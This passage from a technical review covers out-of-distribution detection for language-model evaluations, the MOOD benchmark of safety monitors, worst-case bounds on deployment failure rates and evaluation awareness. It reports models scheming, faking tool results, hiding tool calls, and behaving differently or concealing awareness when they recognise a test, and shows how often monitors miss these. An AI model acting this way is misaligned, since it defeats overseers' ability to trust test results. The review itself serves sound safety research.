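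An embedding distance can show that an input is unusual but not why. Shaheen and Mendelson built a detector whose scores are easier to explain. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable subject such as company takeovers. The detector works as follows:

1. Run the input through the model and record the features that are active at each layer, averaged over the tokens.
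2. Discard features that are active on almost any text, and keep the ten strongest at each layer.
3. Look up how often each of those features led to each of the ten at the next layer when the model read the reference set.
4. Average the negative logarithms of these frequencies. Rare transitions give a high score.

If C(i, j) counts the reference inputs in which feature i was active at one layer and j at the next, and N(i) is the sum of C(i, j) over all j, the estimated frequency is

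$$p(j\mid i) = \frac{C(i,j)+\alpha}{N(i)+\alpha D}$$

where D is the number of features and α is a pseudocount, which serves the same purpose as the one in Parikh's score for one-word answers.

Shaheen and Mendelson compared the detector with the likelihood ratio on Google's Gemma 2 2B:

| Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts | AUROC, feature transitions | AUROC, likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
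| 20 Newsgroups | Sentences from film reviews | 97.8% | 99.9% |
| 20 Newsgroups | Full film reviews | 91.7% | 99.8% |
| One section of AG News | The other three sections | 92.0% | 76.5% |
| Requests in 150 categories (CLINC150) | Requests outside them | 73.9% | 86.6% |

The likelihood ratio worked better than feature transitions when the familiar and unfamiliar texts came from different sources, but worse when they came from different sections of the same news collection. The second case is closer to an evaluator's problem, because a user's request often resembles the evaluation in style but not in subject. Feature transitions did poorly on CLINC150, and Shaheen and Mendelson think the features are too coarse to separate its 150 narrow categories of request.

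Some of the detector's mistakes are reasonable. With business news as the reference set, the science and technology articles it scored as most familiar were mostly about companies' earnings. One reported a smaller quarterly loss at the computer maker Gateway, and its active features concerned acquisitions and financial reporting. For other articles, the features are a less convincing explanation of the score. One of the main transitions for an article about Microsoft's messaging software led to a feature whose label mentions superconductivity.

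The method needs a model with open weights and suitable autoencoders, but this can be a different model from the one under test, because the detector examines only the inputs. An evaluator of a closed model could therefore use it.

### Comparing a whole evaluation with real traffic

An evaluator who has a sample of real requests can also measure how much the evaluation as a whole differs from them. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes a simple procedure. The evaluator pools equal numbers of evaluation prompts and real requests, trains a classifier on part of the pool to tell them apart, and measures its accuracy on the rest. If both sets come from the same distribution, the accuracy should be close to 50%.

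*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) states that the accuracy of a guessing classifier on n test prompts is approximately normal, with mean ½ and variance 1/(4n). For 500 test prompts, the standard deviation is 2.2 percentage points, so an accuracy of 60% would be very strong evidence of a difference.

The accuracy also indicates how large the difference is. If P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of input x in the evaluation and in use, the best possible classifier always picks the source that gives x the higher probability. Its accuracy is

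$$\frac12\sum_x \max\big(P(x),Q(x)\big) = \frac12\,(1+\mathrm{TV})$$

where TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between P and Q. Suppose the evaluation and the real traffic have these mixes:

| Subject | Evaluation | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50% | 10% |
| Medicine | 50% | 30% |
| Everything else | 0% | 60% |

If requests within a subject do not differ between the evaluation and real traffic, the distance is (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6 and the best possible classifier is 80% accurate. A trained classifier may be less accurate, so its accuracy gives a lower bound on the distance, apart from sampling error. The requests it most confidently assigns to real traffic are good candidates for new evaluation prompts.

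Rosenblatt, Benjamini and Gilron (2016), in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, found in simulations that classifier accuracy detects differences less often than dedicated tests do. That is a minor drawback here, because an evaluation almost never matches real use exactly and the evaluator mainly wants to know how much the two differ. A more serious risk is that the classifier learns something irrelevant. If every evaluation prompt ends with a blank line and no real prompt does, it can reach 100% accuracy from that alone. *SimEval-IR* (2026), a toolkit for comparing real and simulated search sessions, checks for this by training two more classifiers, one on metadata alone and one on shuffled labels. It discards the main result unless both have an AUROC below 55%.

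#### Benchmarks and ordinary requests

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. The embedding similarity was 0.19 among the benchmark prompts but 0.055 between those prompts and the real queries. A measure based on shared words gave almost the same figures.

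Any set of prompts on one theme would show a gap like this, and real queries are probably not very similar to one another either. Kaur also computed the maximum mean discrepancy, which is a fairer measure because it accounts for the similarity within both sets, and it also showed a separation. Kaur concludes that the two benchmarks cover a narrow and partly redundant region, but the evidence for redundancy is weak because the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries.

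Kaur points out that the comparison covers only ordinary use. The prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench imitate those of attackers, so they could be far from everyday queries but close to real attacks. No large public collection of real attacks exists to test this.

Benchmarks of ordinary tasks differ from real use too, often in style. Their prompts tend to read like standardised tests or technical documentation, according to *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025), while users write informally and leave out context.

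A mismatch is sometimes deliberate, as when an evaluator oversamples dangerous requests to measure a rare failure. An evaluator can correct for overrepresented prompts by giving them less weight, but reweighting can't supply results for requests that the test left out. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) separates these two problems in 24 language models that simulate users in coding and writing tasks. A simulator has low precision if it does things that real users rarely do, and low recall if it fails to do things that they do. Most of the simulators behaved alike, so adding another similar one would contribute little. Combining simulators that behaved differently produced a mix of behaviour closer to that of real users.

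#### How quickly real use changes

An evaluation may stop matching users' requests as those requests change over time. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) measures such changes in English WildChat prompts collected between April 2023 and May 2024. It uses MAUVE, a score that compares how two sets of embeddings are distributed across clusters. The score is close to 1 when the distributions match and close to 0 when they hardly overlap.

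| Sets of prompts | Average MAUVE score |
|---|---|
| Two random samples | 0.96 |
| Different groups of users | 0.61 |
| Earlier and later prompts | 0.54 |
| Different locations | 0.05 |

The similarity fell as the time gap grew. Later prompts tended to be longer, with more detailed instructions about format. The score for locations is very low. Some of the difference may come from individual users, since the heaviest users often sent the same template repeatedly and a few of them could dominate a small region's data.

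Perplexity hardly reflected any of these changes. Seegmiller and Preum suspect that the models had been pretrained on so much text that they could easily predict any of the prompts. If so, this is a practical example of the problem with using pretraining data as a reference set, because the mix of requests changed a great deal while each request remained easy to predict.

A detector built from the evaluation prompts can track such changes through the share of requests it flags. Suppose its false positive rate is 5% and it flags 12% of this month's requests. The correction used for a judge's errors then puts the share of unfamiliar requests at 7.4% if the detector catches all of them, and at 15.6% if it catches only half. Because the evaluator doesn't know the detection rate for inputs nobody has seen before, 7.4% is best read as a minimum, subject to sampling error.

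#### Signs that a prompt is a test

A model's internal activity can also reveal how artificial an evaluation looks. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to separate prompts that look like tests from those that look like real use. It then applied the probe to four sets of prompts designed to elicit deception. The probe classified 81%, 94% and 100% of the prompts in three sets as tests, but 37% in the fourth, which had short prompts that resembled real situations.

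An agent's evaluation may differ from real use in its environment rather than in the request. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates the two by taking tasks from the institute's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and giving the model summaries of them in the evaluation environment. If a model suspects a test when given a real task in the evaluation environment, but not when given the same task in the real one, the environment is the likely cause.

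Evaluators can reduce both kinds of mismatch by basing evaluations on real use. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes LURE, a method that replays records of real agent sessions and adds a test prompt only at the end, which makes the evaluation almost as realistic as genuine conversations. An out-of-distribution detector for agents should likewise read the whole session, including the tools and their results, because a familiar request can occur in an environment the evaluation never included.

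## Whether unfamiliar inputs are the ones that cause failures

A model can respond well to an input unlike any in its evaluation and fail on one that closely resembles the tested inputs. The table gives an example of each combination of familiarity and outcome, taking everyday English conversations between users and an assistant as the reference set. All but the first example come from *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the MOOD benchmark.

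| | The model behaves well | The model misbehaves |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | A user asks in English for a knock-knock joke and gets one | A user asks whether it is fine to skip a check on new spark plugs, and the model praises the user's sharp mind and agrees |
| Unfamiliar input | A user asks in Swahili for a knock-knock joke and gets one about a banana and an orange | A tool for making playlists returns an error, and the model announces that the playlist is ready |

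Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a safety monitor should look for inputs the model gets wrong, which they call "out of model scope", and that unfamiliarity is only a proxy for these. Two models trained on the same data have the same unfamiliar inputs but make different mistakes. A language model's answers to the same prompt vary between samples, so the corresponding quantity is its probability of failure on each prompt.

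To test how well unfamiliarity stands in for error, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector for image classifiers, one that flags every unfamiliar image and no familiar ones. In 18 trials, the unfamiliar images showed categories of object the classifier had never learned, so it got all of them wrong. The detector still missed more than 7% of the errors in at least half of these trials, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images.

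A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss far more failures in ordinary use, where most inputs are familiar. If 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, and the model fails on all of those and on 5% of the familiar ones, the detector finds only 17% of the failures.

A detector can also flag inputs that the model handles well. When the researchers doubled the brightness of a set of test images, one classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. A detector that flagged every brightened image would correctly identify them as unfamiliar, even though the classifier still recognised four out of five.

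Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, add a third property: whether an input falls within the conditions the system was designed for. They study software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. By the same criterion, a request for a recipe is outside the intended use of a bank's assistant, however well the assistant answers it.

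### Unfamiliar prompts and wrong answers

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) lists prompts unlike the training data and false statements in the training data among the causes of false answers. A model may learn a popular misconception from its training data and repeat it in answer to a very familiar question. *ProEval* (2026), which searches for questions that models get wrong, found failures on questions as ordinary as whether a person can use a mechanical typewriter in a dark room.

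Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, measured how well several scores predict wrong answers. They took problems in school mathematics, finance and engineering and generated 1,000 versions of each, changing names and numbers but keeping the logic. For Llama 3.1 8B, they computed the probability that a wrongly answered version scores higher than a correctly answered one:

| Score | Probability |
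|---|---|
| Perplexity of the problem | 49% to 54% |
| Perplexity of the model's answer | 44% to 48% |
| Distance from the answer to correct answers (nearest neighbours) | 65% to 71% |
| Distance from the answer to correct answers (Mahalanobis) | 74% to 80% |

Perplexity was no better than chance. The distances did much better, probably because their reference set contained only correct answers to other versions of the same problem. They measured how much an answer differed from a correct one, which is closer to measuring reliability than familiarity.

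An evaluator can apply this idea by excluding prompts the model failed on from the reference set. The gain may be small. When Guérin and colleagues removed misclassified images from one monitor's reference set, the monitor caught 77% of errors, up from 75%, and the proportion of its flags that were correct stayed at 68%.

### The MOOD benchmark

MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) tests whether a monitor can detect kinds of misbehaviour that its training did not cover. A monitor is a program that reads a model's conversations and flags unsafe ones. Existing monitors are hard to test this way because they were trained on vast safety datasets, which may already include any failure a researcher can think of. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own monitors on data that excluded certain failures.

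That data consists of 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe and 533,620 general examples of following instructions. The benchmark then tests the monitors on seven other kinds of failure:

| Failure | What the model does | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 583 |
| Deception about function calls | Claims that a failed call succeeded, or pretends to have a tool it lacks | 1,458 |
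| Hidden tool use | Makes a harmful call nobody asked for and conceals it | 1,488 |
| Insecure code | Writes code with a security flaw | 1,998 |
| Scheming | Plans in its reasoning to pursue a harmful goal undetected | 1,006 |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user at the expense of the truth | 2,203 |
| Controlling | Subtly steers the user towards harmful actions | 1,499 |

The first four sets have unfamiliar prompts. The last three pair familiar prompts with unfamiliar answers, so a detector that read only the user's message could not find them. MOOD's monitors read the whole conversation.

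#### Checking that the failures were new

To check that the training data did not contain these failures, Feng and colleagues gave a language-model judge a description of each test set's defining property and used the judge to classify sampled conversations. The judge detected the property in 93% to 100% of the test conversations. In the training data, it detected the property in at most 4% of conversations for six of the failures and in 7.8% for controlling.

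Feng and colleagues attribute most of the matches in the training data to mistakes by the judge. But if the 7.8% figure were correct, over 6,600 labelled conversations would be matches. The basic monitor also caught far more of the controlling conversations than of any other new failure, so the controlling conversations may be less new than the rest. The check covers only the data used to train the monitors, and they acknowledge that the pretraining data of the underlying language models probably included text about such failures.

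#### The monitors

The basic monitor is a guard model, a language model fine-tuned to output the probability that a conversation is unsafe. Feng and colleagues compared it with an ensemble of five guard models, which uses the highest of their scores, and with models prompted to rate a conversation's safety or their own uncertainty about it.

They also combined the guard model with two out-of-distribution detectors. One uses the perplexity of the conversation under a model fine-tuned on safe conversations. The other uses the Mahalanobis distance between the guard model's internal activations on the new conversation and those on safe training conversations. The combined score is

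$$S_{\text{combined}}(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

The weight λ is the largest value that does not reduce the share of familiar unsafe conversations the monitor catches, so choosing it requires no examples of the new failures. Each monitor's threshold is set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

#### Results

With Gemma 2 9B as the underlying model, the monitors caught these shares of unsafe conversations:

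| Failure | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Deception about function calls | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
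| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

Adding both detectors raised the average by 7 points. That average includes the familiar kinds of failure, which the guard model already caught. Over the seven new kinds alone, the share caught rose from 31% to 39%.

The improvement is modest. Letting the guard model alone flag 2% of familiar safe conversations instead of 1% would raise its average to 44.1%, about the same gain as adding the two detectors. The ensemble averaged 37.1%, slightly worse than a single guard model, because its five members gave very similar scores. The best monitor that relied only on written instructions averaged 19.8%.

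Adding both detectors produced a gain of 5 to 8 points for five of the six underlying models, but only 0.4 points for Gemma 2 27B. Feng and colleagues suspect that their training settings did not suit that model. They emphasise that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen monitor with both detectors did about as well as a 32-billion-parameter guard model without them (36.7% against 36.0%).

Training on more kinds of failure helped more than adding detectors. A guard model trained on six of the seven new kinds of failure caught 52% of the kind left out, averaged over the seven choices. Part of that gain comes from overlap between the sets, since two of them involve tools. The gain was also uneven, with 82% caught for scheming but only 2% for insecure code.

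The clearest evidence that unfamiliar and unsafe are different properties comes from 500 harmless conversations that Feng and colleagues machine-translated into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. With the Mahalanobis distance added, it flagged 98.4%, but the same monitor flagged only 1.8% of the conversations with insecure code. Perplexity was less sensitive to the change of language, and the guard model with perplexity flagged 10.9% of the Swahili conversations.

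### When nearly every alarm is false

Harmful requests of a new kind are likely to be rare, which makes false alarms a serious problem even for a detector with good error rates. Suppose 100 of a million requests are both new and harmful, and a detector flags 95% of those and 5% of everything else:

| Requests | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| New and harmful | 100 | 95 |
| All others | 999,900 | 49,995 |

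The detector raises about 50,000 alarms, of which 95 are right, or one in 527. If π is the share of requests that are new and harmful, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{d\pi}{d\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

For half of the alarms to be right, the false positive rate would have to be about one in 10,500.

Better detection of unfamiliar inputs would not solve this, because many unfamiliar inputs are harmless. Suppose another 20,000 of the million requests are unfamiliar but harmless, perhaps because the product has just launched in another country. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would flag 20,100 requests, and only 100 of those alarms, or 0.5%, would be correct.

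At the average rates for new failures in the MOOD results, the guard model would catch about 31 of the 100 harmful requests, and adding both detectors would raise that to about 39. But if the 20,000 harmless requests looked as unfamiliar as the Swahili conversations, the detectors would also add about 19,600 false alarms, or roughly 2,500 for each extra harmful request caught.

A second check can reduce the alarms to a manageable number. If a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% read all 50,000 flagged requests in the first example, about 590 would remain flagged, 85 of them correctly. This assumes that the judge is as accurate on new kinds of harm as on familiar ones, which MOOD's guard models were not.

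Ganguly and colleagues see unfamiliarity as a more useful warning sign, because they expect attacks to differ from ordinary language. Yet on OR-Bench, a test with harmless prompts that look suspicious, their filter wrongly flagged 22% to 25% of harmless prompts when it caught 95% of harmful ones. Llama Guard 3 1B, a small model trained on examples of harm, wrongly flagged 15%.

### The objection that detectors answer the wrong question

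An evaluator who treats a large distance as a sign of failure infers both that the input comes from a different distribution and that the model will handle it badly. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) dispute the first inference in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, and Guérin and colleagues dispute the second.

Li and colleagues mainly criticise detectors that rely on a classifier's internal features or its uncertainty. A classifier learns only the features its task requires. They trained one to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance between features had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. The classifier's training had never required it to tell dogs from cats, so its features for the two almost entirely overlapped.

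Uncertainty fails for a different reason. A classifier can be unsure about a familiar image that shows two objects, and confident about an unfamiliar one that happens to have the right features. Li and colleagues found the same problem with text when they tested a language model that classifies the relationship between two sentences. Thresholds that let 95% of familiar examples pass also let through over 90% of the examples from two other datasets.

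Larger models reduce these errors but do not remove them. Even with features from the largest image model in the study, a classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar images could not fully separate the two. Choosing the most useful features improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, but the best features differed from one unfamiliar dataset to another. An evaluator who does not know what the unfamiliar inputs will look like cannot choose those features in advance.

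Even a perfect model of the familiar inputs is not enough to determine how likely an input is to be unfamiliar. Suppose familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 and 2 respectively. Inputs at −2 and 2 are equally likely under the familiar distribution. But an input at 2 is about 7 times as likely under the unfamiliar distribution as under the familiar one, while an input at −2 is about 1/400 as likely. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an input is unfamiliar depends on this ratio, which can't be calculated without both distributions.

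The objection is strongest against detectors built on a narrowly trained classifier. Feng and colleagues note that a guard model's activations can lose distinctions that did not matter in its training, which may explain why several new failures resembled familiar inputs in those activations. But the Mahalanobis distance worked better with the guard model's activations than with the original pretrained model's, catching an average of 44.8% compared with 39.4%. Features trained for a narrow purpose can evidently still help when that purpose is close to the evaluator's.

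Li and colleagues recommend methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. They doubt that training on examples of "anything else" will work in general, because future inputs may look nothing like the examples. This is less of a problem for an evaluator with a sample of real requests, who can train a classifier to separate them from the evaluation prompts. The classifier can show whether requests from the sample period came from a different distribution than the prompts, but not whether the model handles those requests reliably.

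### Choosing what to test next

A detector's flag can be useful to an evaluator even if it does not predict failure. A flagged request does not resemble the prompts on which the evaluator has measured how often a behaviour occurs, so the evaluator has no measured rate for it. That is a good reason to test more requests like it, but not to block it.

The evaluator can test a random sample of the flagged requests instead of checking every one. If the model fails on none of 300, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate for flagged requests is about 1%. A sample could still miss rare harmful requests. In the example with 50,000 alarms, a sample of 300 would have a 57% chance of containing none of the 95 harmful requests. Sorting the flagged requests by subject and sampling from each group would make the sample more likely to include a small, distinct group.

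Evaluators can then use the results to improve the detector. When Feng and colleagues added 20 of the harmless Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's reference set, the share of Swahili conversations it flagged fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and it caught as many unsafe conversations as before. They already knew that those conversations were harmless. If an evaluator added flagged requests to the reference set without testing the model on them, the detector would stop flagging similar requests, and the evaluator would not know whether the model fails on them.

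A model's own confidence is a poor substitute for these tests. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) examines models trained to predict their own accuracy. Their confidence tracked how often they were right on questions similar to the training questions, but on dissimilar ones it tracked how consistently they gave the same answer. A model that repeats the same wrong answer to an unfamiliar question could therefore look reliable.

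Past failures can also guide the choice of prompts. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) sent each of 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIR-Bench to Qwen 2.5 7B five times in one run and 150 times in a separate run. The share of unsafe answers was 7.5% in both runs, but the number of prompts that produced at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 to 1,554.

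Of the 4,923 prompts with no unsafe answers in the first run, 16% produced at least one in the second. Broadwater and Broadwater used only the first run to predict which ones would. Of the 10% of prompts their classifier ranked riskiest, 41% produced an unsafe answer, about 2.5 times the average. Ranking prompts by their similarity to those that had already failed did almost as well, at 2.4 times the average. For a second model, Gemma 3n E4B, the figures were 1.9 and 1.7. Some of the failures may be the judge's mistakes, since about a fifth of its "unsafe" verdicts were wrong when checked against human labels.

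This method looks for prompts close to known failures, while an out-of-distribution detector looks for prompts far from the whole evaluation. The experiment therefore supports targeted testing in general but does not show that distance from the evaluation would predict failures as well. An evaluator has reason to use both methods, because prompts near known failures reveal more of the same problem, while distant prompts may reveal problems the evaluation missed.

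Targeted tests oversample some inputs, so they give the rate of a behaviour only if the evaluator corrects for this. Mondorf and colleagues searched for the hardest versions of each problem and found drops in accuracy up to five times as large as those from random versions. Those drops show how badly the model can do, but users would rarely send only the hardest versions.

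## From a test result to a claim about deployment

A rate measured in a test holds in use only if four premises are true:

| Premise | Tool that supports it |
|---|---|
| The evaluator estimated the rate soundly | Repeated sampling and statistical tests |
| The model in use is the one the evaluator tested | Behavioural fingerprints and two-sample tests |
| The requests in use resemble the test prompts | Out-of-distribution detection |
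| The model behaves the same way in a test as in use | None of the three |

If any premise is false, the rate in use can differ greatly from the measured rate. Most research examines one premise and assumes the others. Jones and colleagues, for example, assume the third in their forecasts. They note that prompts from a beta test would make this assumption more realistic but would not account for later changes in use.

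### A worst-case bound on the rate in use

Suppose for now that the model does behave the same way in tests as in use. The evaluator can then combine the results of the three tools. A failure in use must happen in one of these ways:

- The tested model fails on a kind of request that the test covered.
- Another model answers the request and fails.
- The test did not cover this kind of request, and the model fails on it.

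The test measured only failures on covered requests. In the other two cases, the worst possibility is that every answer is a failure. Let r be an upper bound on the tested model's failure rate on covered requests, s on the share of requests that another model answers, and u on the share of requests that the test did not cover. The probability that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so

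$$\text{rate in use} \le r + s + u$$

If every check comes back clean, the 3/n rule gives all three numbers:

| Check | Number | Problems found | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples in the test | 1,000 | 0 | r = 0.3% |
| Identity checks | 300 | 0 | s = 1% |
| Real requests reviewed for coverage | 150 | 0 | u = 2% |

The total is 3.3%, 11 times the bound from the test alone. Taking 100,000 samples instead of 1,000 would lower the total only to about 3.0%, while reviewing 1,500 requests instead of 150 would lower it to 1.5%. If all the checks cost the same, the evaluator should do an equal number of each kind, which would give a total of 1.9% with the same 1,450 checks. If the costs differ, the best number of each kind is inversely proportional to the square root of its cost. For example, if a review costs 100 times as much as a sample, the evaluator should take ten samples for every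 review.

Each 95% bound has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one of the three is wrong is at most 15%, even if their errors are related. All three therefore hold together with at least 85% confidence. To have 95% confidence in the total, the evaluator would need 98.3% confidence in each bound, which replaces 3/n with about 4.1/n and raises the total to 4.5%. The 85% figure is cautious when none of the checks finds a problem, because if the three true values added up to 3.3% and the samples were independent, the chance of finding no problems would be below 1%.

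The value of r also depends on the covered requests occurring in the same proportions in deployment as in the test. If some kinds are up to three times as common in deployment as in the test, the failure rate on covered requests could be up to three times as high, and r would have to rise to 0.9%.

### How good the checks have to be

The 3/n rule applies only to random samples, so the reviewed requests must be a random sample of real traffic. Identity checks from a single afternoon provide no bound for the following month. If a provider can recognise the identity checks and send them to the genuine model, 300 clean results put no limit on s.

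The checks must also be nearly error-free. If a check catches only a share d of the problems, its bound rises to 3/(dn). With a judge that catches 80% of failures, an identity check that catches half of substitutions and a reviewer who recognises three quarters of uncovered requests, the total rises from 3.3% to 5.0%. A detector with a 5% false positive rate would also flag seven or eight of 150 covered requests, and a person would have to read the flagged ones before the evaluator could call the result clean.

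The hardest number to justify is probably s. Most fingerprints need dozens of answers, so they identify the model that gave most of those answers, not the one behind any single request. A provider that sent one request in ten to a cheaper model might pass all 300 checks. The 1% would then be a bound only on how often the endpoint sends all its requests to another model.

The share of uncovered requests can also be far above 2%. If 60% of real requests are about subjects missing from the test, the bound is over 60%, which makes it useless. Testing a random sample of 300 uncovered requests and finding no failures would reduce their contribution to the bound from 60 percentage points to 0.6. This requires another 95% bound, which lowers the minimum joint confidence to 80%.

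### Evaluation awareness

Test results can't support claims about deployment if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Evaluation awareness is the ability to distinguish an evaluation from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) separates this ability from a model's tendency to consider unprompted whether it is being evaluated and act on the answer. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness was measured.

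Current models can distinguish evaluations from real use. Li and colleagues showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked questions such as whether the exchange was meant for a real task or for assessment. The AUROC ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

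Conventional tests can be even easier to recognise. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own work. Depending on the kind of test, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from conventional tests as evaluations, but only 5.4% of those from ChatGPT users. Its reasoning mostly cited obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

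Suppose a model recognises tests at these rates, never fails when it suspects a test, and fails on 10% of all other requests. It would fail on at most 0.11% of test prompts, so a test of 1,000 samples would have at least a 33% chance of finding no failures. In deployment, it would fail on about 9.5% of requests. That is nearly three times the 3.3% bound, even if this model answered every request and the test covered every kind of request.

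### How behaviour changes under observation

In the simplest experiments, researchers tell the model that it is under observation. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, added a note before each prompt saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation. The note greatly reduced the measured bias in almost all the models tested.

The effect can go in either direction. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* reports that when a system prompt announced that safety researchers would review the answer, Claude Opus 4.7 became about 34 percentage points less likely to refuse harmful requests, while Qwen3-235B became 22 points more likely. Claude perhaps treated the requests as authorised research.

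Telling models that they are being observed sometimes has hardly any effect. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) placed hints in questions and recorded how often models mentioned the hints in their reasoning. The models did so in 20.7% of trials normally and in 21.8% of 1,911 trials when told that someone was observing their reasoning. If the trials were independent, the 95% interval for the difference is about −1.5 to 3.7 percentage points, which rules out a large effect on this behaviour.

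An explicit announcement is a stronger cue than a careful test would contain. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, therefore changed the models' internal activity instead. They identified the activity associated with awareness of a test, then strengthened or weakened it while the model worked. The share of harmful tasks that the models carried out in realistic scenarios changed as follows:

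| Model | No steering | Steering towards awareness | Steering away from awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 36% | 56% | 29% |
| Distill-Qwen | 12% | 28% | 9% |
| Qwen3 | 20% | 22% | 42% |

QwQ and Distill-Qwen carried out more harmful tasks when they were more aware of being tested, possibly because they assumed that nothing in a test has real consequences. Qwen3 carried out twice as many when it was less aware as when it was more aware. A test that the models recognised could therefore make QwQ look more dangerous than it is in deployment, and Qwen3 look safer.

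Other researchers edited the models' written reasoning. Removing remarks about being in a test led to more covert harmful actions, and inserting them led to fewer, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a 2025 talk by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. But Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite a later study of open reasoning models in which such edits had at most small effects.

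Comparisons of different prompts are weaker evidence. *The Prompt Is the Tell* also found that six models refused evaluation prompts 7.5 to 13.0 points more often than prompts that resembled real use. The evaluation prompts may have contained more requests that a model ought to refuse.

The effect varies in size and direction, so an evaluator cannot correct a measured rate with a fixed factor. The evaluator would have to know how the particular model reacts to the particular test.

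### Awareness that the model does not mention

Developers often measure evaluation awareness by having a judge look for remarks about it in the model's reasoning. A lack of such remarks is poor evidence that the model did not recognise the test. Donnelly and colleagues cite UK AI Security Institute results for two Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned an evaluation unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

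A model can also act on its awareness of being tested without mentioning it. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to add type hints, a kind of annotation, to Python code more often in tests than in deployment. They then resampled the models' reasoning until their detector found no mention of a test. The difference in type-hint use between tests and deployment was still 7.0% in one model and 65.3% in another.

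Reading the model's internal activity does not yet solve the problem. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* that linear probes could distinguish evaluation prompts from real ones in all six open models, but the probes' scores barely predicted which answers would mention a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer when it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. This gave them a label for each answer, which they used to check other methods. None of the three kinds of method they tried, including ten linear probes, could reliably predict the symbol from the model's activity before it appeared.

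The model added § to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a set of exam questions, but to only 5.0% of its answers to the harmful requests in HarmBench. When the system prompt announced an evaluation, the HarmBench figure rose to 94.3%. A model that easily recognises one benchmark may therefore treat another as real use.

A model's awareness of being tested can increase during training even when nobody intends it. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examined a part of the o3 model's training that was meant to improve general abilities. Over that part, the share of samples from alignment tests in which the model remarked on being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. In one test of whether the model falsifies logs, reasoning about oversight or rewards outside the scenario fell from 54.9% of samples at the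 end of that training to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned not to write such reasoning down.

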